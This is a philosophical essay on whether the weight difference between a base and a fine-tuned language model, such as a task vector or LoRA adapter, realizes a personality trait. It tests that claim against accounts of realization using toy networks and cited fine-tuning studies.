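# Can the difference between two networks be what realizes a trait?

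## Traits, training and the difference between two networks

Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that continue text. Training a model further changes its behaviour. For example, it may flatter its users more or write like an extrovert. The old and new networks are lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers can subtract one from the other, number by number. They call the result a task vector, a delta or a diff. A plainer name is the *weight difference*. Some researchers speak of it as if it were the trait that the training produced.

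In philosophy of mind, the *realizer* of a higher-level property is the physical state in virtue of which a system has that property. For example, a certain arrangement of carbon atoms realizes the hardness of a diamond. The question here is whether the weight difference realizes the trait. An obvious objection is that the difference produces behaviour only in combination with the network it is added to.

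In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on dialogues that display a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then subtracted the original network from each of the ten new ones to get ten "personality vectors". In the abstract, they suggest that these vectors "encode generalizable representations of personality", but towards the end of the paper they describe them as signals that highlight features of the original network "rather than fully encoding the traits themselves". Only the first description comes close to saying that the vectors realize the traits.

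### Weights, activations and further training

A neural network computes an output from an input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units' outputs for a particular input are the network's *activations*. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the sequence and running the network again produces an answer.

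Activations change with each input, but the weights stay the same until someone changes them, usually by training. During training, an algorithm evaluates the network's outputs against examples or with a reward, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve those outputs. A long first round on general text gives the network its command of language. Later, shorter rounds turn it into an assistant, or give it a speciality or a particular manner.

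The *base model* is the network before the round of training that gave it the trait, and the *trained model* is the network after that round. A base model in this sense may already have been fine-tuned. Sun and colleagues call the network they subtract "pre-trained", but it is the "Instruct" version of Llama, which Meta had trained to follow instructions.

### How researchers score a trait

A trait is a lasting disposition to behave in a certain way across many inputs. A disposition persists when nothing triggers it, so an agreeable model is still agreeable while it is processing no input, just as a glass is fragile while it sits in the cupboard. This makes the weights a more natural place to look for the realizer of a trait than any passing activation. It also means that researchers can't observe a trait directly, so they score samples of behaviour instead.

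The easiest samples to collect are answers to personality questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers before and after alignment training, which fits a model to its developers' and users' preferences. It found higher self-reported agreeableness and openness after training, and lower neuroticism. Sun and colleagues put the 44 items of a standard inventory to their models as an interview and had a GPT model mark the replies on a five-point scale. The base model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, the model they had trained to be agreeable scored 4.69, and the model they had trained to be disagreeable scored 1.33.

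It is unclear whether questionnaire scores measure traits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item inventory to 56 models and separated two reasons for a high score, the trait, t, and a response bias, b, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. On a five-point scale with its midpoint at 3, the average answer to items such as "I worry about things" is t + b, and the average answer to reversed items such as "I keep my cool" is 6 − t + b. A higher t raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher b raises both, so a questionnaire with both kinds of item can distinguish trait from bias. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five of the models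 gave the same answer to every item.

These figures describe differences between many models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model before and after training. If training raises b by half a point and leaves t alone, a questionnaire without reversed items will show a half-point gain in the "trait", and the weight difference will then appear to realize something the model does not have.

Scoring what a model does is safer than relying on what it says about itself. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items into situations in which a user asks for advice and must choose between two actions, only one of which displays the trait. They sampled 20 free-form answers per situation and had another language model decide which action each answer recommended. The score is the share of answers that recommend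 the action displaying the trait. Across 25 models, self-reports predicted these recommendations poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. A claim about what realizes impulsiveness should therefore be about the recommendations.

### Subtracting one network from another

The weight difference became a common research tool with Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ for the complete list of a network's weights. Then the weight difference is

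τ = θ(trained) − θ(reference),

where the *reference model* is whichever network one subtracts, usually but not necessarily the base model. Anyone can add the difference to a network of the same architecture at a chosen strength λ, which gives a new network with weights θ + λτ. If θ is the base model that served as the reference and λ is 1, the sum is the trained model. This is a fact of arithmetic, not a finding: whoever adds back what they subtracted gets the network they started from, with all its traits.

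Researchers still apply the idea to traits. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) defines a direction in weight space for a trait such as "evil", and subtracting that direction should weaken the trait. The method builds the direction without training a second network.

One can also compare what two networks do with the same input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes the activations h of both networks at the same layer and the same token position, and subtracts:

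δ(x) = h(trained, x) − h(reference, x).

This *activation difference* depends on the input x. A single weight difference therefore gives rise to a great many activation differences, one for every combination of input, layer and position. (The vectors in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) look similar but come from a single network, whose activations in answers that show a trait differ from those in answers that do not.)

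The third object is the *adapter*, a weight difference that engineers train and store as separate small matrices. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen during training. Beside it the engineers train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W₀, and the layer then computes

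h = W₀x + BAx.

The weight difference at this layer is the product BA. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the adapter took up about 35 megabytes and the original network 350 gigabytes. One can store the two separately or merge them into W₀ + BA, and subtracting BA from the sum recovers W₀. The network computes the same outputs whether or not they are merged.

Hu and colleagues note in a footnote that deploying an adapter still requires the 350-gigabyte model. A trait can nonetheless seem to be located in the adapter, because the adapter is a file that people can name, upload and swap for another.

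### A network with two weights

A very small network makes the difficulty easy to see. It has one hidden unit and two weights: w leads from the input to the hidden unit, and v leads from the hidden unit to the output. The input is always 1. The hidden unit computes max(0, w), and the output, which serves as the trait score, is

v × max(0, w).

Suppose the base model has weights (w, v) = (2, 0). Its hidden unit has an activation of 2, but the second weight multiplies this by zero, so the score is 0. Training changes v to 3 and leaves w unchanged, so the trained model (2, 3) scores 3 × 2 = 6. Subtracting the base model's weights from the trained model's gives the weight difference (0, 3), which is also a list of two weights and so can be run as a network. Its hidden unit computes max(0, 0) = 0, so its score is 3 × 0 = 0.

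| Network | Weights (w, v) | Hidden activation | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Weight difference, run by itself | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Trained model | (2, 3) | 2 | 6 |

The base model and the difference have the trait only together. The activation difference depends on where one measures it. It is 2 − 2 = 0 at the hidden unit and 6 − 0 = 6 at the output.

The toy example leaves out a lot. It has only one possible input, so its trait is a single output rather than a disposition across many situations. Its base model also starts from zero, whereas the base model of Sun and colleagues was already rather agreeable. But its central feature has a counterpart in real networks. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained language models to respond to words according to an arbitrary lookup table, which no earlier training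 could have taught them. A very small adapter was enough to store the table. The base model supplied the ability to use it, and the stored table, they write, "produces nothing on its own".

### Realizing, causing and being useful

Two weaker claims often pass for the claim that the difference realizes the trait.

One of them is the causal claim that the difference brought about the change in behaviour. This is plainly true in the toy network, where the base and trained models share the same w, differ only in v, and score 0 and 6. Ilharco and colleagues provide good evidence for the same claim in a real network. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. When they subtracted the weight difference from the base model, the share fell to 0.8 percent, while subtracting a random difference of the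 same size left it at 4.8. The drop therefore depended on which numbers they subtracted, not just on disturbing the network. But the base model already produced toxic text 4.8 percent of the time, so the difference added later was not what realized that disposition.

A causal claim of this sort is about a change from one network to another, but a claim about what realizes a trait is about a single network as it is now. Suppose somebody typed the weights (2, 3) into a computer by hand, without any training. The network would still score 6, and something about it would realize the trait, even though there would be no base model to subtract.

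The other weak claim is that the difference helps people detect, predict or adjust the trait. It can do this well without being what realizes the trait. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) asked how much one can learn from an adapter's weights without running the base model. A program that read only the adapters predicted their accuracy on a set of science questions, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured accuracy. It did far worse at identifying which emotions an adapter's training data contained. But all the language adapters in the study belonged to the same base model, Llama-3.2-3B, and the program learned to predict the accuracy of the adapter and base model working together. It didn't need the base model as an input because the base model never varied. Likewise, anyone who knows that w is 2 in the toy network can work out the score from v alone.

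A network can keep a trained behaviour even after most of the traces that help investigators identify it are gone. *Narrow Finetuning* reports that an automated investigator that saw the activation differences identified the details of a network's hidden training over 30 times better than investigators who could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces in those differences, though this sometimes weakened the learning too.

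Defending the strong claim therefore takes more than a causal story and a good predictor. It also requires knowing what a realizer must do and whether the result of a subtraction can do it. A defender will point out that no part of a system works alone, and that philosophers distinguish a *core realizer*, the part that most readily counts as playing the crucial causal role, from the *total realizer*, the larger state that suffices for the property. The difference also depends on the choice of reference model. Subtracting (1, 3) from the trained toy network instead of (2, 0) gives (1, 0), which does not contain the new weight. Is one of these subtractions the right one? Is it enough that adding a difference produces the behaviour and removing it eliminates the behaviour? How much of the behaviour does the original network contribute, and does the same difference produce the same trait in another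 network? If the difference is spread over many weights, does a single thing still realize the trait, and if not, is the trait any less real?

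## What a realizer must do, and whether a difference can do it

Philosophers use the word "realize" for several relations, and a weight difference fits some of them better than others. In *Realization Relations in Metaphysics*, Baysan (2015) surveys four and does not choose among them, because they serve different purposes. He finds that all four require a realizer to necessitate the property it realizes and to explain why the system has it.

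These accounts deal with pain, blood pressure and diamonds, not weight differences. The conclusions about networks below extend the accounts, and some of their proponents might disagree.

### Sufficiency and constitution

*Two Views of Realization* (Wilson 2001) divides the standard view of realization into two theses. The *sufficiency thesis* is that anything that has the realizer must also have the property it realizes. The *constitutivity thesis* is that the realizer consists entirely of intrinsic physical states of the individual that has the property. A woman's height is intrinsic, but being taller than her sister is not, because that also depends on her sister.

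Early materialists identified each mental state with a particular brain state, which made the brain state both necessary and sufficient for the mental one. Later, the comparison with computers persuaded many philosophers that very different physical systems could be in the same mental state. They stopped claiming that any particular brain state was necessary, but still held that it was sufficient. The same reasoning applies to traits. Two networks with very different weights can both be agreeable, so neither set of weights is necessary for agreeableness, but each should guarantee it.

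A weight difference does not guarantee the trait. In the toy network with weights (w, v), the difference (0, 3) scores 0 by itself. Adding it to a network with weights (−1, 0) gives (−1, 3), which also scores 0 because the hidden unit turns negative numbers into zero.

The same is true of language models. Adapters usually don't change the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, so the weight difference is all zeros there. If the difference were run by itself, every token would become the same list of zeros. It would then compute the same probabilities for every prompt, so it would have no disposition to be agreeable, or to be anything else, across many inputs.

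The sufficiency thesis rules out what Wilson calls *emergent realization*, in which the same physical state would realize a different mental property if the world around it were different. Such a state would not by itself determine which property the system has. The weight difference does not determine this by itself either, because setting v to 3 yields a score of 6 when w is 2 but only 3 when w is 1.

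People who swap adapters in and out of one base model can easily overlook this, because the base model stays the same. Wilson describes a similar oversight about biological fitness, an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce. Biologists can write that an organism has an expected 2.2 offspring without mentioning its environment, because the environment is usually a constant in their calculations. But the figure means nothing without some environment, and two physically identical organisms can differ in fitness if they live in different places.

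Wilson concludes that the realizer of an organism's fitness extends beyond the organism into its surroundings, which violates the constitutivity thesis. The realizer of a network's trait does not need to extend beyond the trained model, because the trait belongs to that model and the model contains whatever the difference lacks. So the complete set of weights can satisfy both theses, at least if we take for granted the computer and software that run the model.

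### Core and total realizers

Philosophers' favourite example of a realizer also fails the sufficiency thesis. They have long said that the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of thin nerve fibre, realizes pain, but Baysan points out that stimulating them in a Petri dish produces no pain.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker dealt with the problem in 1981 by distinguishing core realizers from total ones. In Wilson's formulation, the core realizer is what most readily counts as crucial in producing or sustaining the property. The total realizer includes the core realizer and more, and it suffices for the property. For pain, the total realizer is a state of a system that includes sensors in the skin, the C-fibres, the spinal cord and several regions of the brain.

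Wilson's other example is a blood pressure of 120/80. A person may have this pressure because of clogged arteries and a strong heart, which make up the core realizer. But these don't guarantee 120/80 on their own, because the pressure also depends on the rest of the circulation, so the total realizer is a state of the whole circulatory system. It does not include the person's brown hair, which is not a state of that system. It also excludes the oxygen in the air, which Wilson counts as a background condition even though the circulation couldn't function without it.

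Defenders of the weight difference can use this distinction to make their best reply. They can concede that the difference does not suffice for the trait and say that it is the core realizer, while the whole trained model is the total realizer. They can argue that the difference needs a base model just as C-fibres need a nervous system, so it should not be held to a higher standard than C-fibres.

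The reply is fair, but it makes the claim weaker than it sounds. Wilson notes that what people pick out as the core depends partly on "the questions we ask" and on what they already know. If somebody asks why the trained toy network scores higher than the base model, the answer is v, because nothing else changed. (Philosophers of biology would call v the actual difference-maker, a factor that actually varies among the systems being compared and accounts for their different outcomes.) But if somebody asks how the trained network arrives at a score of 6, the answer is that it multiplies w, which is 2, by v, which is 3. Halving either weight halves the score, so the two matter equally. An engineer comparing networks that all have v at 3 and differ only in w would probably call w the core.

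A related proposal has the same consequence. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists Endicott's idea that realizers are context-sensitive *INUS conditions* among the accounts of realization. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit burns down a house only if something flammable is nearby, and houses also burn down for other reasons. In the toy network, having v at 3 is an INUS condition of scoring 6. It is insufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of the combination (2, 3), which is sufficient but unnecessary, since (3, 2) also scores 6. Having w at 2 is an INUS condition for the same reasons, although training did not change w.

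A core realizer also has to be a proper part of the system. The weight v is a proper part of the toy network, and its value equals the change only because it started at zero. Real training usually starts from nonzero weights and changes a great many of them. If it changes all of them, the part that changed is the whole network, so calling it the core doesn't pick out a proper part. Adapters don't entirely avoid this problem, since merging one typically changes every entry of each matrix it modifies.

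Some defenders may go further and treat the base model as a background condition, like oxygen, which would make the difference the total realizer. Wilson rejects a similar move about the mind. He argues that if philosophers may put as much as they like into the background, then the firing of a single neuron could totally realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green, given the right surroundings in each case. The same move would allow a single weight to realize agreeableness in one network and skill at chess in another.

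Wilson holds that people discover rather than decide what belongs to a system, and he offers a rough test for telling the system from its background conditions. Physiologists who learn more about the circulation can describe its core and total realizers more precisely, but nobody expects them to add much about the background conditions. By this test, the power supply is background, but the base weights belong to the system, because learning in more detail how the trained model arrives at an agreeable answer requires studying them.

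This makes the whole trained model a safe but not very informative answer to the question of what realizes the trait, because the model surely contains weights that have nothing to do with the trait. In Baysan's parallel example, being red and square necessitates being red, but a thing isn't red because it is red and square, since being square does nothing to explain its color. A better answer would leave out the irrelevant weights, and it takes experiments to find out which those are.

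### Conditional powers

Shoemaker later proposed a different account, which compares properties by what they enable a thing to do. Gibb explains it in *The Entailment Problem and the Subset Account of Property Realization*, using Shoemaker's example of a knife. A steel knife has the power to cut wood. Its shape gives it a *conditional power*, the power to cut wood if it is steel. The shape alone is not enough, since a knife-shaped piece of butter cannot cut wood.

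On the *subset account*, one property of an object realizes another if the first confers all the powers that the second confers, and some others. Scarlet realizes red in this sense because being scarlet gives an object all the powers that being red does, and more.

This looks promising for the weight difference, because in the toy network, having v at 3 confers the conditional power to score 6 if w is 2. Conditional powers are as real as any others, and v contributes to the score just as the shape of the knife contributes to the cutting.

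But a conditional power is not enough. Shoemaker counts two conditional powers as the same only if they are powers to do the same thing under the same conditions. An agreeable model has the power to recommend the agreeable option when a user asks for advice. The difference confers the power to do so when a user asks for advice *and the other weights are suitable*. The extra condition makes this a different power, so the trait's powers are not a subset of those the difference confers.

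The complete set of weights passes the test. The weights (2, 3) confer the power to score 6 with no further condition on the network. They also confer powers unrelated to the present score. For example, raising v by 1 would raise the score to 8, whereas in the network (3, 2), which also scores 6, it would raise the score to 9.

Defenders could redefine the trait as a disposition to behave agreeably when added to a particular base model, which the difference has almost by definition. But that disposition is not the trait anyone set out to explain, because researchers score networks that answer questions. A difference does not answer any until someone adds it to a network.

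There is also a problem with the subset account itself. Gibb argues that a property can pass the test without sufficing for the property it supposedly realizes. Her example is a circuit with three switches and four coloured bulbs. Having switch A in position 1 confers two conditional powers:

- to light the yellow bulb if switch C is in position 5;
- to light the green bulb if switch C is in position 5 and switch B is in position 3.

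Now take the property of having A in position 1 and B in position 4. It confers the power to light the yellow bulb on the same condition as before. It does not confer the power to light the green bulb, because B can't be in positions 3 and 4 at once. All of its powers are therefore among those that A's position confers. On the subset account, having A in position 1 then realizes having A in position 1 and B in position 4, even though A's position plainly doesn't fix B's. (The circuit has further powers that spoil this simple version, and Gibb replies with a more complicated pair of properties that brings the problem back.)

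Shoemaker objected, in correspondence with Gibb, that adding a second property never takes away a conditional power. He claimed that even a knife made of butter has the power to cut wood if it is steel, although nothing can exercise this power because nothing is both butter and steel. Gibb answers that, on the usual logic of conditionals, anything follows from an impossible condition, so the butter knife would also have the power to make wood explode if it is steel. It is hard to take such powers seriously.

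An earlier version of the subset account had a similar gap. It required that whatever can cause the realizer can also cause the realized property. A review of Shoemaker's book *Physical Realization* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argued that something could then have the realizer without the realized property, and Gibb reports that Shoemaker has since withdrawn the requirement. So even if someone showed that a weight difference confers all the powers of a trait, they would still have to show that every network with the difference has the trait.

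### Working parts

Scientists who want to know what underlies a capacity usually take the system apart. The philosopher Carl Gillett's account of realization fits this practice. White (2018) presents it in *The Realization of Qualia, Persons, and Artifacts* with Gillett's example of a diamond. A diamond is hard because it can scratch other surfaces without getting scratched. Its carbon atoms can't scratch anything, but they can form bonds that hold under stress. The properties and relations of the atoms realize the hardness because the diamond has its powers in virtue of theirs, not the other way round.

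On this account, a weight need not be agreeable by itself to help realize agreeableness. But a diamond's atoms realize its hardness together. If a jeweller completed a diamond by adding a last layer of atoms, that layer alone would not realize its hardness.

Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, add that it sometimes matters how one divides a system into parts. The mass of a pile of sand is the sum of the masses of its parts, whether those are grains or half-grains. But the division matters for the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell that lets sodium in and so starts a nerve impulse. One stretch of the protein is a helix with evenly spaced positive charges. While the cell is at rest, the voltage across the membrane holds the helix in place. When the voltage weakens, the helix rotates outwards and the channel opens. An arbitrary chunk of the protein wouldn't explain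 how this happens. The channel's opening has a *mechanistic* realizer, which consists of working parts and their organization in space and time.

Does a weight difference consist of working parts? Suppose that training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52. The connection with this weight is a working part, because it multiplies an incoming activation by 0.52 and passes on the product. The increase of 0.02 is not a second connection. If the incoming activation is 10, the product is 5.2. We can write this as 5.0 + 0.2 to separate the old weight's share from the increase's, but we can also write it as 2.6 + 2.6. As with the pile of sand, the total is the same however we divide it.

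The comparison with sand fails at the next step. Suppose the unit applies max(0, x) and its other inputs add up to −5.1. With the old weight the total is −0.1, so the activation is 0. With the new weight the total is 0.1, so the activation is 0.1. The increase alone would give a total of 0.2 − 5.1 = −4.9, so the activation would be 0. The activation of 0.1 comes from the whole weight of 0.52 acting together with the other inputs, and no share of it belongs to the 0.02.

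Wilson and Craver also describe how neuroscientists find working parts. To find out what a component does in the mechanism, they destroy or stimulate it and watch what happens to the whole, or they set the whole to work and record what happens in the components. When a researcher subtracts a difference that covers the whole network, something changes everywhere at once, so a change in behaviour tells the researcher little about what any one component does.

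Shoemaker, as quoted by Baysan, agreed that a theory needs a role for the small parts of things, but he did not think that the properties of those parts realize the properties of the whole. For him, a trait's realizer would have to be a property of the whole network, such as having a particular complete set of weights. The dispute makes little difference here, because the increase of 0.02 is neither a working part nor a property of the whole network that suffices for the trait.

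### Doubts about realization itself

Wrenn (2010), in *The Unreality of Realization*, denies that there is any such relation as realization. He accepts a relation as real only if it makes a causal difference to what things do. Distance passes this test, because how fast two bodies accelerate towards each other depends on how far apart they are. Wrenn argues that realization fails it because if a physical state realizes pain, it does so necessarily. The same physical state could not occur without realizing pain, so whether it realizes pain can't make a causal difference.

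One could object that the connection between a realizer and what it realizes isn't necessary, because C-fibres realize pain in a working organism but not in a Petri dish. Wrenn replies that the organism makes the difference in this comparison. Besides, one can always count such enabling conditions as part of the realizer, and then the connection is necessary again.

This reply counts against the claim that the weight difference realizes the trait. If the difference yields the trait in one base model but not in another, the base model separates the two cases. If we count the base model as part of the realizer, then the realizer is the trained model rather than the difference.

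On Wrenn's view, a sentence of the form "this realizes that" can be true without there being a further thing called realization in the world, just as people can have fathers even though he denies that fatherhood is a genuine relation. So a sceptic can still ask which physical facts about a network guarantee that it is agreeable. Scientists already ask such questions without using the word "realization". When Wilson and Craver ask how cognitive scientists conceive of realization, their short answer is "They don't". Scientists talk instead about neural correlates and mechanisms. Even if we gave up the word, then, the same questions about sufficiency and working parts would arise for the weight difference.

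### Merged and unmerged differences

A realizer must be present in the system whose property it realizes. It is not obvious that a weight difference is.

After ordinary training, the computer stores the weight as 0.52, and nothing in the file marks 0.02 of it as new. Someone who has only the trained model can't work out the difference. Like being taller than one's sister, exceeding another network's weight by 0.02 isn't an intrinsic property, so it fails the constitutivity thesis.

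The 0.02 may instead be a fact about the weight's past, but such a fact doesn't seem able to realize a trait. Some properties do depend on the past. A perfect copy of a dollar bill is not a dollar bill, because the Treasury didn't make it, and Wilson and Craver allow for *historical* realizers to deal with such cases. But they also remark that only present properties seem to contribute to a thing's causal powers, since many different histories could lead to the same powers. Traits are dispositions, so they count as causal powers, and a weight of 0.52 has the same effect on them whether it fell from 0.60 or rose from 0.50.

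An unmerged adapter is different, because the computer stores it separately. Suppose the base weight of a connection is 0.50 and the adapter contributes 0.02. For an incoming activation of 10, the computer calculates 5.0 from the base weight and 0.2 from the adapter, then adds them. Calculating the 0.2 is now a physical event in the machine. The adapter also has its own input and output, and an engineer can remove it without changing anything else. This makes it a plausible working part, though it still needs the rest of the mechanism.

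After the engineer merges the adapter, the computer performs the single multiplication 0.52 × 10 = 5.2 instead. The outputs stay the same up to rounding, and for practical purposes so do the traits. Is it the adapter that realizes the trait before the merge, and something else that realizes it afterward?

This wouldn't be absurd, because most philosophers accept that different physical states can realize the same property. But Lawrence Shapiro, whose argument Wilson and Craver endorse, counts two systems as different realizations only if they produce the capacity in relevantly different ways. Replacing each neuron in a brain with a silicon chip that contributes to thought in precisely the same way would not create a different realization. Merging an adapter probably doesn't either, because it replaces W₀x + BAx with (W₀ + BA)x, which is the same calculation with the brackets in another place.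 If so, the trait has the same realizer before and after merging, and storing the adapter in its own file gives us no further reason to think that the adapter realizes the trait, though separate storage matters a great deal to engineers who want to ship or remove a behaviour.

There is even less reason to count an activation difference as present. If the same input produces an activation of 5.2 in the trained model and 5.0 in the base model, the 0.2 does not occur in either network. The one small exception is at the first matrix with an unmerged adapter, where both networks still receive the same x. Their outputs there differ by BAx, which the trained model does compute. At later layers the inputs differ too, and the trained model generally no longer computes the difference anywhere.

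### When training removes something

So far, training has added something to the network, but it can also remove something. For example, a network might have a single input, which is always 1, and two connections that lead straight to the output. The excitatory connection has a weight of 6 and the inhibitory one has a weight of −6, so they cancel out and the base model scores 0. Training then deletes the inhibitory connection by setting its weight to 0, and the trained model scores 6.

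| Network | First weight (excitatory) | Second weight (inhibitory in the base model) | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Trained model | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Weight difference, run by itself | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The last row is surprising. This difference scores 6 all by itself, so it seems to meet the demand for sufficiency that the difference in the other toy network failed. But it scores 6 by way of the second connection, which carries nothing in the trained model. The trained model's score comes entirely from the first connection, which was there before training and has a zero in the difference. Wilson's complaint about the standard view was that sufficiency and constitutivity often hold of different things, and this is a neat example. The difference suffices for the score but is not in the trained model. (It would not even suffice if the inhibitory path ran through a hidden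 unit and training deleted only the second half of the path. The difference would then have a zero in the first half, and by itself it would score 0.)

The deletion caused the score to rise, but it can't be the core realizer of what the surviving path produces. The core realizer is what produces or sustains the property, and nothing flows through a connection with a weight of zero. Similarly, a driver who releases the brake on a slope causes the car to roll, but the slope keeps it rolling.

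The absence of the inhibitor does belong to the total realizer. Baysan observes that a total realizer must specify what is absent from the relevant surroundings as well as what is present. An excitatory weight of 6 guarantees a score of 6 only if nothing counteracts it. Deleting the inhibitor meets that condition, which was missing before, and the old excitatory path then produces the score.

We cannot tell from the difference alone that this is what happened. Another base model might have the weights (0, 0), and training might build a new second connection, producing (0, 6). The trained model also scores 6, and the difference is again (0, 6). Here the changed weight is the path that produces the score, so it has as good a claim to be the core realizer as any part of a network could have. The same difference describes an addition in this model and a deletion in the other, and we need the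 weights of the trained models to tell which is which.

It would be useful to know whether training a personality trait into a chat model is more like an addition or a deletion. Sun and colleagues ended up describing their personality vectors as signals that highlight features of the original network, which would fit a deletion at least as well as an addition.

The following table gives a verdict for each account. The accounts come from the philosophers, but the verdicts on networks do not.

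| Account | What a realizer must do | Weight difference | Complete trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Suffice for the trait and consist of intrinsic states of the network | Fails: it needs a base model, and once merged it is a relation to another network | Passes, given a computer to run it |
| Core realizer | Be the part that most readily counts as crucial in producing or sustaining the trait | Possible for the changed weights at their present values, if they are a proper part; depends partly on the question; fails for a deletion | Does not apply: the core is only a part |
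| Total realizer | Be a state of the system that suffices for the trait | Fails, unless the base model counts as mere background | Passes, but includes irrelevant weights |
| Subset account | Confer all the powers of the trait and others besides | Fails: its powers are conditional on the base model | Passes |
| Mechanistic account | Consist of organized working parts that together produce the behaviour | Merged: not a working part. Unmerged: one plausible working part among many | Contains the mechanism, along with much else |
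| Scepticism about realization | Nothing, because there is no such relation | Still does not guarantee the trait | Still guarantees the trait |

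## Choosing the network to compare with

The verdicts so far are based on the assumption that the reference model is the base model. But subtracting any network of the same shape from the trained model and then adding it back restores the trained model, including the trait, even if that network is badly chosen or unrelated. So the trait's return doesn't show that the reference was the right one.

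### Several references for one network

The trained toy network has weights (2, 3) and a score of 3 × 2 = 6. The table compares it with three networks that all score 0.

| Reference model | Weight difference | Activation difference at the hidden unit | Activation difference at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 3) | 2 | 6 |

The difference in the first row, (0, 3), would place the trait in the second weight, v, but the difference in the second row, (2, 0), would place it in the first weight, w. These differences have no changed weight in common. In the last row, the difference is the whole trained model. The activation difference at the hidden unit also depends on the reference. The activation difference at the output doesn't, but it shows only that the trained model scores 6 and the others score 0.

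The rows differ because the score is the product of the two weights, so it is 0 unless both are nonzero. If an engineer starts from (0, 0) and raises v to 3, the score stays at 0 until she also raises w to 2, which brings it to 6. If she raises w first, the score rises only when she raises v. Comparing with a network that already has one weight in place therefore attributes the whole increase to the other weight.

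Requiring the reference to lack the trait rules out very little. The network (−3, 7) also scores 0, because the hidden unit turns −3 into 0, and subtracting this network from the trained model gives (5, −4). Any pair of numbers whose first member is 2 or more is the difference between the trained model and some network that scores 0.

### Different weights, same function

Even after we choose a reference, the difference isn't fixed, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Doubling w doubles the hidden activation, and halving v cancels this out. The network (4, 1.5) therefore scores 1.5 × 4 = 6, and it agrees with (2, 3) on every other input too. But subtracting (2, 0) from it gives (2, 1.5), so now both weights seem to carry the trait.

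Rescaling the reference in the same way helps. The network (4, 0) computes the same function as (2, 0), and subtracting it from (4, 1.5) gives (0, 1.5), so the whole change is in v again. Preferring the smallest difference doesn't help, because (2, 1.5) has length √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 and (0, 3) has length 3, so that rule would favour the rescaled network.

Hidden units can also swap places. Suppose a base model has two hidden units, with weights (2, 0) and (5, 0), and its output is the sum of what they contribute. Training changes the first unit to (2, 3), so the difference is (0, 3) for the first unit and (0, 0) for the second. If we list the trained model's units in the opposite order, (5, 0) and (2, 3), the output is the same, since the order of a sum doesn't matter. But subtracting the base model now gives (3, 0) and (−3, 3), so three of the four weights appear to have changed instead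 of one.

Real networks have many more of these symmetries. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer in a language model has thousands of units. Many language models use smoother functions than max(0, x), so doubling one weight and halving the next may not cancel out exactly, but these models contain other pairs of weights for which it does. For example, doubling an adapter's matrix A and halving its matrix B leaves their product, BA, unchanged. This is a good reason to identify the weight difference with the product rather than with the two matrices in the file.

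Ordinary fine-tuning rarely causes this problem because it moves the weights in small steps. The seventh unit of a layer normally still corresponds to the seventh unit in the base model, so subtracting the base model compares each unit with its own earlier state. In two networks that started from different random weights, the seventh units have no special connection, so engineers who want to combine such networks first try to match up their units. Subtracting the base model therefore makes the difference readable, which is a strong practical reason to do it but doesn't show that the difference realizes the trait.

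A claim about what a part of the network does is often more robust than a claim about which numbers changed. The path from the input through the hidden unit to the output contributes 6 in both (2, 3) and (4, 1.5), and 0 in each of the three references in the table. The claim that this path carries the trait therefore holds under both rescaling and a change of reference, but the claim that v carries the trait does not hold under either. This network has only one path, so the path's contribution is just the score, but in a larger network the claim would distinguish one path from many others.

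### What each reference isolates

The base model is the usual choice. Subtracting it isolates everything that one round of training changed, including things unrelated to the trait, such as a habit of writing in the format of the training dialogues. The difference leaves out whatever part of the trait the base model already had. For instance, Sun and colleagues' agreeable model scored only 0.45 points higher than its base model, which was already fairly agreeable. The difference between the two can explain that rise but not the agreeableness that was there before training.

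One can go further back and subtract the *raw pretrained model*, the network before it was trained as an assistant. This makes sense if the question is how much of an assistant's agreeableness comes from all its later training. But the difference then also includes the ability to follow instructions, the tendency to refuse harmful requests and everything else the network learned in that training.

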